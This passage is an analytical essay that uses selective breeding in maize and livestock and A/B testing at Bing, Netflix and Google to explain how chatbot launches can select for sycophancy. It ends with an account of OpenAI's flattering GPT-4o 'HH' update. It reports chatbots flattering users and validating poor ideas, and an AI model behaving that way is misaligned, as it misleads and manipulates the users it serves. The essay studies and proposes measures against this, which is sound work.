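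Geneticists disagree about what else kept the response going. One possibility is that genes interact. A variant that does nothing in one genetic background may matter in another, so selection can expose new usable differences as it changes the background. Dudley finds support for this in crosses between high and low lines, whose offspring had less oil than the midpoint between their parents. Another possibility is mutation. Hill argues that lines this small must have lost much of their original variation through inbreeding, so new mutations must have supplied a growing share of the response. Each generation's mutations add the equivalent of only about 0.1% heritability, but they accumulate. Mice so inbred that they began with no genetic differences had no existing variants that could interact, yet selection for high and low weight produced lines that differed by about 20% of the average after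 50 generations.

Dudley thinks mutation probably helped but may have mattered less than the other sources. A later review, *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (Hill, 2010), cites an analysis whose conclusion lies between the two positions: variation among the founders supplied most of the response in Illinois, and mutation must have supplied some of it.

### Selecting in the opposite direction

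In 1948, after 48 generations, the Illinois researchers tested how much variation remained. They split each line in two, continued to select one half as before and selected the other half in the opposite direction. Two notes in a maize researchers' newsletter provide the data to calculate heritability in the first generation after the split. Woodworth and Leng give the averages for the seed planted, and *Illinois chemical strains*, by Leng and Woodworth, gives the averages for the crop grown from it. The last column below shows the heritability, which is the difference between the crops divided by the difference between the seed lots.

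| Line | Difference between seed lots (percentage points) | Difference between crops (percentage points) | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| High oil | 2.82 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| High protein | 4.57 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Low oil | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Low protein | 1.30 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

These figures come from a single season, so the small differences in the low lines mean little. The high lines, however, clearly still had plenty of usable variation. All four reversed lines eventually responded. The reversed high-protein line even reached the same low extreme as the low-protein line, according to Heller, although its ancestors had been selected for more protein for almost half a century.

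Researchers later reversed selection again, starting two new lines from generation 100 of the high-protein line. One may have accidentally crossed with an older reversed line. In the other, protein fell more than twice as fast as in the high-protein line over the same years. Protein in the high-protein line also fell a little, probably because of field conditions or a change of instruments, so without that line for comparison the researchers would have overestimated the effect of reverse selection. The tests on Ash lacked this kind of comparison.

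The high-protein line shows that a trait can stop responding to selection in one direction and still respond easily in the other. Selecting the highest-protein ears no longer raises the yearly average, even though the ears vary in protein as much as ever. If chatbots behave similarly, a model that selection can't make any more flattering may still be easy to make blunter.

### Forecasts that failed

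Three times during the first 50 generations, researchers predicted what the four lines would do next by extending recent trends. *Predicted and actual responses during long-term selection for chemical composition in maize* (Leng, 1961) compared these predictions with the results and found that at least 9 of the 12 were wrong. After ten generations, one geneticist expected all four lines to level off, but three of them kept changing. The low-protein line then barely changed for about twenty generations, so a second researcher expected it to stay the same, but its protein content began to fall steadily. After generation 50, researchers expected no change in the high-protein line, but its protein content rose by more than three percentage points in the next ten generations.

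The breeder's equation did little better. Leng estimated realized heritability from each stretch of about ten generations and used it to predict the response over the next ten. Of 24 predictions, 14 were too high, 5 were too low and 5 were reasonably accurate. In this experiment, the equation usually didn't hold for the five or ten generations that breeders had hoped it would.

Leng made more accurate predictions by splitting oil content into its parts. Most of a kernel's oil is in the germ, so total oil depends mainly on how large the germ is and how oily it is. By extending the trends in each part from generation 40, Leng predicted 14.9% oil for the high line at generation 60. The breeder's equation predicted 17.2%, and the actual figure was 14.8%. For the low line, Leng's method predicted 0.65% and the equation predicted 1.20%, against an actual 0.77%. These results are encouraging but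 not conclusive, because Leng made the predictions after the results were in and for only two lines. They suggest that forecasts of flattery in chatbots might be more accurate if they tracked separate habits, such as undeserved praise and failure to correct mistakes, rather than a single overall score.

Strong selection can also produce little visible progress. Racehorse breeders favor winners as sires, and published estimates put the heritability of racing performance at almost 50%. Yet Hill finds little improvement in winning times at the Kentucky Derby since about 1950. Hill considers several explanations, including a physical limit on speed and a lack of useful mutations, and finds none convincing. Without an explanation for why such strong selection on a heritable trait fails, we should be careful about assuming that weaker selection on chatbots must succeed.

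### Traits that nobody selected

As protein rose in the high-protein maize line, starch fell from 327 grams per kilogram in generation 67 to 234 in generation 99. Part of this drop is arithmetic, because protein and starch are shares of the same kernel. Other changes were less predictable. The University of Illinois College of ACES notes that by the 1930s researchers could see that low-protein plants stayed green longer than high-protein ones.

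Protein rose from 109 to about 150 grams per kilogram over 70 generations in both oil lines, although researchers were selecting for more oil in one and less in the other. A genetic link between oil and protein would make protein levels in the two lines diverge, so it cannot explain why both rose. Chance or changes in growing conditions may have caused the increases. If a chatbot selected for engagement became more flattering, it would help to know whether a similar chatbot selected for something else did the same.

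Researchers can make this kind of comparison in chickens because they have kept a flock descended from 1950s meat chickens and bred without selection since 1957. Hill describes an experiment in which researchers raised males from this flock alongside a commercial strain from 2001. On the same modern diet, the commercial birds weighed 2,903 grams at 42 days and the old strain weighed 641 grams. On a 1957 diet, the weights were 2,271 and 591 grams. The modern diet therefore added 50 grams to the old birds and more than 600 to the commercial ones. Hill attributes about 80% of the total improvement to genetics.

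The faster growth came with more leg problems and fatter birds. At eight weeks, fat made up 15.3% of the carcass in a 1991 commercial strain and 9.4% in the unselected flock. Breeders then began to select against both problems. By 2001, the difference in fat had narrowed slightly, from 5.9 to 5.3 percentage points, while the birds continued to get heavier.

The improvement in legs was larger. The breeding company Aviagen compared three of its 2005 lines with unselected descendants of the same stock from 1972. The modern birds weighed more than twice as much at 42 days, yet 75% had good leg health, compared with 68% of the unselected birds. Aviagen was assessing its own products, and a breeder may define good leg health differently from an animal welfare inspector. Still, the comparison suggests that fast growth did not have to cause leg problems, and that breeders could reduce them once they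 also selected for leg health.

Dairy cows changed more slowly. Over almost 50 years, the average yield of US Holsteins rose from about 6,000 to 12,000 kilograms of milk a year. Hill attributes about half of the increase to genetics and the rest to feeding and management. Meanwhile, fertility fell by roughly 1% a year.

Farming also changed over those decades, which might have reduced fertility by itself. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* describes a University of Minnesota experiment that helps to rule this out. From 1964, the university kept two groups of Holsteins under the same conditions, selecting one for milk and leaving the other unselected. The selected group followed the national trend, in which milk yield rose by 79% by 2004 and cows needed about 30 more days to conceive. Neither milk yield nor fertility changed in the unselected group, so the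 shared conditions did not cause the decline. The experiment also suggests that genetics contributed more than half of the increase in milk, although management at one university farm may have changed less than it did across the country.

The genetic link behind this decline is fairly weak. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites a correlation of −0.18 between protein yield and daughter pregnancy rate, which is the percentage of a bull's non-pregnant daughters that become pregnant in each 21-day period. This is about as weak as the 0.2 in the illustrative launches, although it is a correlation between genetic values and doesn't include measurement error. Over several decades of strong selection for production, the effects of a link of roughly this size can add up to a serious problem.

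### Selecting on several traits at once

The breeders' remedy was *index selection*. Instead of ranking animals on milk alone, they estimate each animal's genetic value for several traits, multiply each value by a weight and add up the results:

I = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is the estimated genetic value for one trait, and each weight b usually reflects how much that trait is worth to a farmer. Breeders select the animals with the highest total, I. A bull with very productive daughters can rank below one whose daughters are slightly less productive but conceive more easily.

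A small weight on fertility can be enough to stop its decline. Suppose breeders know each animal's genetic values for milk yield and fertility exactly and measure both in standard deviations. They give milk yield a weight of 1 and fertility a weight of w. If r is the correlation between the two values, the expected change in fertility is proportional to r + w. When r is −0.18, fertility falls if w is zero and stays the same if w is 0.18. Under these ideal conditions, a weight of 0.18 would have prevented the decline, and milk yield would still have improved at √(1 − r²), or about 98%, of the rate without it.

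In practice, selecting for fertility takes more data because fertility is hard to measure. The heritability of daughter pregnancy rate is only about 0.04, so most of the difference between two cows comes from management, health and luck. One daughter's record correlates at only about 0.1 with her father's genetic value. Averaging the records of 100 daughters raises the correlation to about 0.7, much as a larger A/B test gives a better estimate of a small difference. *Variance components and correlations of female fertility traits in Chinese Holstein population* explains that a trait with low heritability can still have enough genetic variation to select on. Cows differ so much in fertility that even a small genetic share leaves useful differences among bulls.

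Fertility did respond to selection. Denmark, Finland and Sweden have included it in their index since 1994, and the genetic trend for fertility among their Holstein bulls has risen. The United States introduced a national genetic evaluation for daughter pregnancy rate in 2003, according to *Genome-wide association and genomic prediction for a reproductive index summarizing fertility outcomes*. *Identification of genes associated with reproductive function in dairy cattle* reports 15 years of improvement in breeding values for this trait. It attributes part of this improvement to indexes that include fertility and to the use of DNA data in estimating breeding values. Each percentage-point increase in the value a bull is predicted to pass on corresponds to about four fewer days between calving and conception.

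Selection was not the only cause of the recovery. Daughter pregnancy rates have been rising since 2000, before the national evaluation began, and *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* points out that the actual rates rose faster than the genetic ones. Better management, including programs that schedule insemination, must have caused part of the rise. But genetics makes a large difference under the same management. In one comparison, first-time mothers in the best genetic quarter for fertility became pregnant 30 days sooner than those in the worst quarter. The difference was 36 days for cows that had calved before.

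An index can only improve what its measures capture. *Targeted use of automated estrus detection and strategies to improve fertility outcomes* notes that a higher daughter pregnancy rate may mean that cows ovulate sooner after calving, need fewer inseminations, or show stronger signs of being ready to mate. The rate does not distinguish between these. Similarly, a chatbot's sycophancy score might improve because the model has become more honest, or because it has given up only the few kinds of flattery that the test detects.

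Slingshot's check on Ash only rejects candidates that are more sycophantic than the current prompt. An index that penalized sycophancy would also raise the scores of less sycophantic candidates.

### How far the comparison with launches holds

Chatbot companies do not have the conditions that produced the maize results. The Illinois researchers selected directly on oil content, whereas a company that selects for engagement affects flattery only to the extent that the two are linked. In its first nine generations, the high-oil line moved by about half of the original standard deviation per generation, three times as far as the 0.17 per launch in the illustrative calculation.

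The maize experiment also had more than a hundred rounds of selection. Chatbots have probably had a few dozen launches at most, and Meta's series covers fifteen versions. That may be enough to change a trait under direct selection, since the maize lines were far apart after ten generations. But if a trait is only weakly linked to the one being selected, any change after a few dozen rounds may be hard to distinguish from chance.

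Inheritance makes an even larger difference. If each generation of maize had lost a tenth of the accumulated gain, as in the launch model with a carry-over of 0.9, the high-oil line would have leveled off at 69 grams of oil per kilogram. That is 22 grams above its starting point, assuming each generation added 2.2 grams. The line actually passed 200 grams. Inheritance does not protect every gain, however. Hill describes an experiment in which researchers selected fruit flies for more bristles for 80 generations. When selection stopped, the number of bristles dropped sharply, because some of the variants that added bristles also harmed the flies.

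A series of launched models also lacks anything like the maize lines' large store of rare genetic variants. A losing candidate's habits, whether useful or manipulative, disappear unless developers reuse them or training produces them again.

Developers can correct a chatbot faster than breeders can correct a herd. Dairy breeders selected for milk for decades before adding fertility to their indexes, and then had to wait for new generations of cows. OpenAI reduced ChatGPT's teaser-style phrasing with a single update.

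## Hundreds of small launches at Bing and other websites

Search engines and online shops were using A/B tests to decide what to launch long before chatbots became popular. Microsoft alone now runs 100,000 a year, according to *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2025). Carry-over is close to 1 in ordinary software, because a new button or ranking rule stays in the code until somebody changes it. If weak selection adds up anywhere in technology, it should do so on websites, and it does. However, companies that add up the gains from their winning tests usually overestimate the total.

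### Tiny gains at Bing

The best-known record comes from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Kohavi and Thomke (2017), in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments*, report that tests helped Bing find dozens of revenue-related changes to make each month, which together raised revenue per search by 10% to 25% a year. Five years at those rates would multiply revenue per search by about 1.6 to 3.

The typical change must have been tiny. If "dozens" means 24 a month, the average change added less than 0.1%. There were exceptions, such as a new way of displaying ad headlines that raised revenue by 12% in 2012, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States. But Kohavi and colleagues cite an analysis of thousands of Bing experiments in which effects rarely exceeded 0.3%. They also report that Airbnb's search team ran 250 experiments over a year and a half and raised conversion, the share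 of visitors who book, by 6% in total. The average successful experiment added 0.3%, so only about 20 of the 250 can have succeeded.

Most ideas fail elsewhere too. At Google and Bing, about 10% to 20% of experiments have positive results. Across Microsoft as a whole, a third of ideas help, a third make no difference and a third do harm.

Bing's engineers also had to monitor page speed, which they weren't selecting for. New features tend to slow a page down, and the company had found by adding artificial delays that every 100 milliseconds changed revenue by 0.6%. It therefore held back any feature that slowed Bing by more than a few milliseconds until the team had sped up that feature or something else. Slingshot's sycophancy check on Ash is a similar limit on a side effect. If a limit like this allows small increases, they can add up. Fifty features that each add two milliseconds could all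 pass and together add 100 milliseconds. A company that allows each update to be slightly more flattering than the last has the same problem, and would need a second limit on the total change since a fixed date.

Kohavi and Thomke don't explain how they arrived at 10% to 25% a year. If they added up the results of winning tests, the true figure is probably lower.

### Why winning tests overstate progress

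The main reason is the winner's curse. Suppose a company tests 250 ideas whose true effects on engagement follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2%. Each test has a standard error, or typical random error, of 0.2%. The company launches an idea if its measured effect is at least 0.39%, which is 1.96 standard errors above zero, the usual threshold for statistical significance. About 21 ideas pass. Their measured effects average 0.52% and add up to almost 11%.

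True differences and random errors contribute equally to the spread of these results, so on average only half of a measured effect is real. The 21 launches actually raised engagement by about 5.4%. If the standard error were 0.4%, only a fifth of each measured effect would be real.

That fraction corresponds to heritability in the breeder's equation. It is the variance of the true effects divided by the total variance of the measured ones. The winners' measured advantage corresponds to the selection differential, and the true gain corresponds to the response to selection.

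In *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, Kessler applied a correction of this kind to A/B tests that Amazon ran in 2023, assuming that the company launched every feature that met a standard threshold on an engagement metric. The corrected total gain from the launched features was 41% of the measured total. The correction also changed which teams seemed most successful. One product group kept more than half of its measured gain, while another kept only a fifth.

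*Winner's Curse* (Lee and Shen, 2018) describes an earlier correction, developed at Airbnb, for the total effect of many launches. The expected exaggeration in a test depends on its standard error and on how far the true effect is from the launch threshold. An idea whose true effect is well above the threshold doesn't need luck to pass, as one below it does. Nobody knows the true effects, so Lee and Shen use estimates instead and resample the data to measure the uncertainty in the corrected total. Their method doesn't identify which launches were overrated.

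In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) checked corrections for individual tests against 167 experiments at Meta that the company had later repeated on new users. Shrinking every first result by the same rule, as Kessler does, reduced the average error relative to the repeat by 12%. Shrinking very large effects less than small ones reduced it by 21%. A few ideas do have large effects, as the Bing headlines did, and a uniform correction shrinks their results too much.

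A company can launch the best version and still overestimate its effect because of the winner's curse. In simulations in *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), picking the version with the highest raw result was the best way to avoid missing a better one, even though that result was too high as a forecast. So correcting the estimates gives a company a more accurate view of its progress but doesn't weaken the selection.

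Novelty can also inflate test results. People may click on a feature because it is new, then ignore it a month later, after the test has ended. For engagement, fading novelty has the same effect as a carry-over below 1, even though the code hasn't changed. Other effects might grow over time. If users slowly come to rely on a chatbot for comfort, a two-day test will miss most of the increase in use.

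Adding up test results also assumes that each change has the same effect whatever else the company launches. If two changes both make the same button easier to find, the second helps less once the first is in place. Kessler lists this as a limitation of the Amazon estimates. Chou, Gray and colleagues make the same assumption for Netflix in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), and consider it reasonable because the company makes many modest changes to different parts of its product. It is less reasonable for a chatbot, where almost every update affects the same replies. For example, users might like either of two updates that each add a little warmth but find the combination irritating.

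### Replications with millions of users

In 2023, a marketing study of 919 visits reported that rounding the corners of a website's buttons raised the share of visitors who clicked by 55%. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites, with about 1.9 to 2.9 million users each, and measured increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns*, by Kohavi, Linowski and Vermeer, reports a fourth test with 7.4 million users of a Russian wholesaler's website, in which the share who put something in their cart was 0.07% lower with rounded corners.

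The original study had very little *statistical power*, which is the chance that a test will detect an effect of a given size. For the usual 80% power, each version needs about

n = 16σ²/δ²

users, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome between users and δ is the smallest difference the test should detect. On the original website, about 7% of visitors clicked. Detecting a 2% relative increase in that share would take about 520,000 users per version. Halving δ quadruples n, so detecting a 0.3% increase, the size of a typical success at Airbnb, would take about 23 million. With fewer than 500 visits per version, only an enormous measured effect could reach significance, so any significant result was bound to be a large exaggeration unless the true effect was enormous too.

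These button tests were part of a larger project. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports eight replications of four popular design ideas, with a median of 2.4 million users per test. All eight effects were substantially smaller than earlier claims. Two were significant in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction.

Even tests of this size could not reliably measure effects on purchases or revenue per user in a practical amount of time, so the researchers had to use more sensitive measures, such as clicks and items added to carts. Companies choosing what to launch face the same problem. They may care most about revenue or whether customers stay for years, but their tests can detect changes in clicks much sooner. Low statistical power therefore adds noise to selection and also pushes companies to select on measures other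 than the outcomes they care about.

### Judging a launch rule at Netflix

Netflix runs thousands of A/B tests a year, and it wanted to know whether it was launching the right versions. Chou and colleagues call the outcome a company really cares about, such as long-term retention, its *north star* metric. A *proxy* is a quicker or more sensitive metric that stands in for it. A *decision rule* is how the company chooses what to launch from test results, such as launching the version with the largest significant gain in the proxy.

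Chou and colleagues compare rules by asking how much the north star would have changed in total if a company had used each rule to decide all its past tests. Simply applying a rule to the old results and adding up the winners' measured gains in the north star gives a biased total, because of the winner's curse. If the number of users in each test is fixed, including more tests doesn't remove the bias and only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong total.

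Their solution is to avoid using the same users to choose the winner and to measure its gain:

1. Split the users in each past test at random into several groups, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside and use the rest to choose a winner under the rule.
3. Measure the winner's effect on the north star in the fold that was set aside.
4. Repeat this for every fold and every test, and average the results.

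Luck that helped a version win in step 2 can't help it in step 3, because the users are different. The estimate is usually slightly too low, because the rule is applied to less data than it would have in practice. Using more folds reduces this error.

Chou and colleagues applied the method to 123 Netflix tests of changes meant to increase engagement, such as better recommendations. They compared three rules for choosing which version to launch. Netflix's existing rule was to launch the version with the largest significant gain in an old proxy. The second rule was the same but used a new proxy. The third was to launch the version with the largest gain in the new proxy, as long as its gain in either proxy was significant.

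Both alternatives did better than the existing rule. The last rule would have increased the total gain in the north star by an estimated 33%, and Netflix adopted it. The evidence for that figure is moderate, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09. If the rules were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear by chance 7% to 9% of the time. The obvious method ranked the last rule far above the other alternative, while the corrected method found little difference between them.

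So a company can select for the wrong thing for years and still make progress, because its proxy is partly right. The Netflix result also shows that a company can strengthen selection for long-term retention just by changing its metric, without running more tests or building better candidates. This is good for users if they stay because the product is useful, but if some stay because a chatbot flatters them, a better proxy for retention will also strengthen selection for flattery.

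### Measuring which effects go together

A proxy can look good just because heavy users score higher on it. Kohavi and Thomke give an example from Microsoft Office, where people who see more error messages are less likely to stop using the software. Heavy use explains both, since people who use Office more see more error messages and rarely leave.

When choosing a proxy, its correlation with the north star across users matters less than whether changes that raise the proxy usually raise the north star too. Chou and colleagues give the example of clickbait. People who click a lot may also be loyal customers, but adding clickbait won't make anyone more loyal.

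In their simplest model, a company launches a change whenever its measured effect on the proxy is positive. The expected gain in the north star per test is then

0.40 × C / √(V + N)

where C is the covariance between the true effects on the proxy and on the north star, V is the variance of the true effects on the proxy, and N is the variance of the noise in measuring them. This is the formula for a correlated response, g = iρσ, with the selection intensity of 0.40 that applies when a single candidate has to beat the current version. The north star can be replaced by any other trait. If engagement is the proxy and flattery is the trait, the formula gives the expected change in flattery per test.

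C is hard to measure. If one group in a test happens to include more heavy users, both its clicks and its retention will look higher, even if the change did nothing. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) shows that the covariance of the measured effects is the covariance of the true effects plus a noise term. Adding users to each experiment removes the noise term, but adding more experiments doesn't.

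The error can be large. In the simulations by Chou and colleagues, each version has a million users. With the same noise levels, a proxy could correlate with retention at 0.4 among users even though its true effects are unrelated to those on retention. The obvious method would estimate as much gain from this useless proxy as a company would really get from a proxy whose effects correlate with those on retention at 0.8.

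Breeders have a similar problem. Two traits can go together in cows because the same genes affect both, or because cows on good pasture do better on both. Only the genetic part predicts the response to selection, so breeders separate it by comparing relatives, which share genes but need not share a pasture. One of the methods that Bibaut and colleagues propose is similar. It compares each user's outcome on one metric with the average effect on a second metric among other users in the same experiment. These users share the change under test but not each other's luck, so any covariance that remains across many experiments comes from the changes. Dividing this covariance by the standard deviations of the true effects gives a correlation, the counterpart of the genetic correlation between two traits.

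A chatbot company could use this method to measure the link between engagement and flattery. It would need to score a sample of each user's conversations for flattery in every A/B test, including tests of updates that it rejected. Hundreds of tests of minor adjustments might give a good estimate, while fifteen major versions would be too few. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of changes the company had tried. If past updates mostly fixed errors and improved speed, their effects would be a poor guide to the effects of an update that changes the chatbot's personality.

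The same caution applies to forecasting long-term retention from short-term engagement. The forecast Bibaut and colleagues describe allows a change to affect retention in other ways, but only if those effects are unrelated to its effect on engagement. A flattering update that increases use this week and slowly destroys trust would break that condition.

### Google's ads and the long term

Google found such a conflict in its own business. Showing more ads raises revenue at first. But *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the research, explains that the extra ads are of lower quality and that people gradually look at and click on ads less. Some also stop coming back. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) calls the change in users "ads blindness".

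An ordinary A/B test doesn't separate the effect of how many ads people see from the effect of what they have learned about ads. To separate them, the researchers showed different ads to two groups for a long period, then showed both groups the same ads. Because the groups were alike at the start, any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had learned. When Google took this learning into account, it found that showing fewer ads earned more money in the long run, and it cut advertising on mobile devices by 50%.

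In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), the same researchers suggest using their methods to study other long-term changes, including how often people visit a website. A chatbot company could give one group of users a more flattering model for several months, then return everyone to the same model and see whether that group still used or trusted it more.

Bing had a similar conflict with search quality. Kohavi and Thomke explain that worse search results make people search again and click on more ads, so Bing's share of searches and its revenue go up for a while, but people would eventually switch to another search engine. Bing therefore decided to aim for fewer searches per task and more tasks per user.

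Both companies could solve the problem by looking further ahead, because annoying their users would eventually cost them money. A longer test will also help against flattery that users grow tired of, but not against dependence on a chatbot, because dependent users may return even more often after a year than after a week. Long-term retention would then favor the influencing model more strongly than a short test does. A company would need a metric that counts dependence against a model, much as dairy breeders had to add fertility to their index.

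### What a holdout can measure

A company can measure the combined effect of many launches more directly with a *holdout*, a small random group of users whom it keeps on the old version for months or years and compares with everyone else. According to Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Facebook runs thousands of A/B tests a day and keeps a holdout group that sees none of the changes, to measure their cumulative effect.

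This comparison avoids all three problems with adding up the results of winning tests. The company doesn't use the holdout to pick winners, so there is no winner's curse. Novelty effects have time to fade, at least for older changes. And users outside the holdout experience all the launches together, so the total includes any interactions between them.

A holdout can also be small, because the total effect of many launches is much larger than the effect of one. On the website with the rounded buttons, detecting a single 0.3% increase in clicks would take about 23 million users per version. If twenty such increases added up to 6%, a holdout of about 58,000 users and a comparison group of the same size would be enough.

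For the same reason, a holdout would be a good way to detect a slow drift in flattery, but retention figures alone won't reveal it. If the holdout's users return 10% less often than everyone else, the newer models may be more useful, more flattering or both. The company also has to score conversations from both groups, using the same test, for flattery and other behavior that influences users. These scores would still miss effects that don't appear in the chatbot's replies, so the company would have to ask users whether they have become lonelier or more dependent.

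Maintaining the holdout is harder for a chatbot than for a website. The company has to keep running an old model, and people in the holdout may leave for a competitor as that model falls behind. Those who stay may be unusually loyal, so comparing only the remaining users would be misleading. The company should therefore track everyone it originally assigned to each group, including those who left. It could also send the same prompts to the old and new models, which would show how the replies have changed, but not how users respond to them.

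A holdout also doesn't show what caused the drift. *Misadventures in experiments for growth* (2019), on Google's data science blog, recommends long-term holdouts for measuring the eventual impact of changes after launch, and distinguishes this from testing a hypothesis with an experiment. To tell whether launch decisions or training caused the drift, the company needs to have saved the candidates it didn't launch.

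## The GPT-4o updates to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. The update had done well in an A/B test, but some OpenAI staff had doubts about it before the launch. Outsiders know more about this launch decision than they usually do, partly because OpenAI published two accounts of the mistake. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) later reconstructed the decision for the New York Times, which had interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

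### Four checks before a launch

The update changed GPT-4o, the model that people got by default when they opened ChatGPT. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, or about one every ten weeks. As of May 2025, OpenAI ran four kinds of checks on the combined model that resulted from each round of training changes:

- Offline evaluations scored the model on fixed sets of tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. OpenAI treated these scores as a proxy for how useful the model would be.
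- Expert testers spent a long time talking with the model and judged whether it felt right. Staff called this a "vibe check".
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up facts, mainly to track its progress.
- A small A/B test compared users' ratings, preferences and usage patterns.

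None of these checks measured sycophancy, so in a breeder's terms it had zero weight in OpenAI's selection index. OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the New York Times that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Turley said this was controversial at the time because OpenAI had judged its work by how impressive the research was. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly was an important measure for OpenAI.

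### How HH won

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, hoping to improve its science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and A/B tested them with some of its users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

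The vibe check went less well. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's milder account says that some testers felt the model was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal test result. In either case, the decision-makers knew that expert testers had doubts and that users liked the model, and they followed the users' preference. OpenAI later described this as "the wrong call".

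The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved intelligence and personality. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about a day.

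HH is the clearest known example of a flattering candidate winning on engagement, but it is only one example. If OpenAI tested five candidates and flattery had no effect on engagement, the most flattering one would still win one time in five. HH may also have been better at something else that users wanted, since every candidate had already scored well on intelligence. The result is therefore consistent with a positive correlation between flattery and engagement, but it is weak evidence of how strong that correlation is.

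Users may have liked HH in the test but hated it in public because an A/B test reports averages, while a public reaction comes from the people who feel strongly. HH could have pleased most users a little and appalled a few. Users may also have grown tired of the flattery. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, OpenAI said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

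A longer test would have favored a different candidate if people tire of flattery, but it would still have favored HH if most people went on enjoying it. In the second case, only the complaints stopped HH. OpenAI doesn't report in either of its accounts whether people used ChatGPT less in the days after the launch, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

### Candidate numbers at OpenAI and Meta

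If OpenAI's A/B test compared five candidates, the selection intensity was about 1.16. OpenAI had already narrowed many versions to a handful in a separate round of selection for intelligence and safety. That round would have changed flattery only if flattering versions tended to score better or worse on the intelligence and safety tests.

Meta compared more versions while preparing its Llama 4 models in 2025. It used Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena, where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies could enter several private versions at once, with no obligation to release them or reveal whose they were. Meta entered 27 before the Llama 4 release. The true number is probably higher, because the count excluded the Arena's specialized leaderboards, such as those for vision and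 code.

The best of 27 candidates is on average about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. Meta had about five times as many candidates as our hypothetical OpenAI test, but selection of the top one would have been less than twice as intense. The actual pressure toward flattery may have been much weaker, because some of the 27 may have been nearly identical and Meta did not have to release the version with the most votes. Arena votes also record which answer people prefer, not whether they return the next day.

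Testing more candidates makes the winner's curse worse. If all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a random error of about 10 points, the top version would score about 20 points above average by luck alone. *The Leaderboard Illusion* used simulations to show that companies testing many versions in parallel could plausibly explain why first place on the leaderboard changed so quickly.

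### Where the flattery came from

OpenAI traced HH's flattery mainly to training. The update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thought that together they might have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Combined, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Employees gave the New York Times a simpler explanation, saying that they had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked when training HH.

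Changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together. For example, suppose each new reward signal is given 30% as much weight as the main one. Adding one new signal leaves the main signal with 77% of the total weight, and adding three leaves it with 53%. If flattery rises sharply only when the main signal has less than 60%, developers who test each change separately will never see it. They would have to test the combined model for flattery, and OpenAI had no such test.

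Factors other than training probably contributed to the sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites an OpenAI model designer who said that the update launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects. OpenAI first responded by changing the system prompt, which it said reduced much of the harm. The company had also seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

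How much the launch decision added depends on whether HH flattered users more than the losing candidates did. The reports give some reason to think so, because the recipes differed and HH was the version that worried Model Behavior. But OpenAI has not published the losing candidates' scores, whereas Slingshot did publish such scores for Ash.

The most defensible reading is that training produced the trait, and the launch decision failed to stop it and perhaps made it somewhat stronger. That is still a serious failure of the launch decision, because the A/B test was supposed to be a check on training but could not be an independent one when both used the same kind of evidence. A model that has learned to get thumbs-ups will tend to get more of them in the test too, whether or not its answers have improved.

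### The flattering version that OpenAI kept

OpenAI restored a version from late March called GG, which was also flattering. Altman had just written, after the trouble with HH, that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates. But GG was also better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it. OpenAI did not want to lose those gains by going back further, so it returned hundreds of millions of people to GG.

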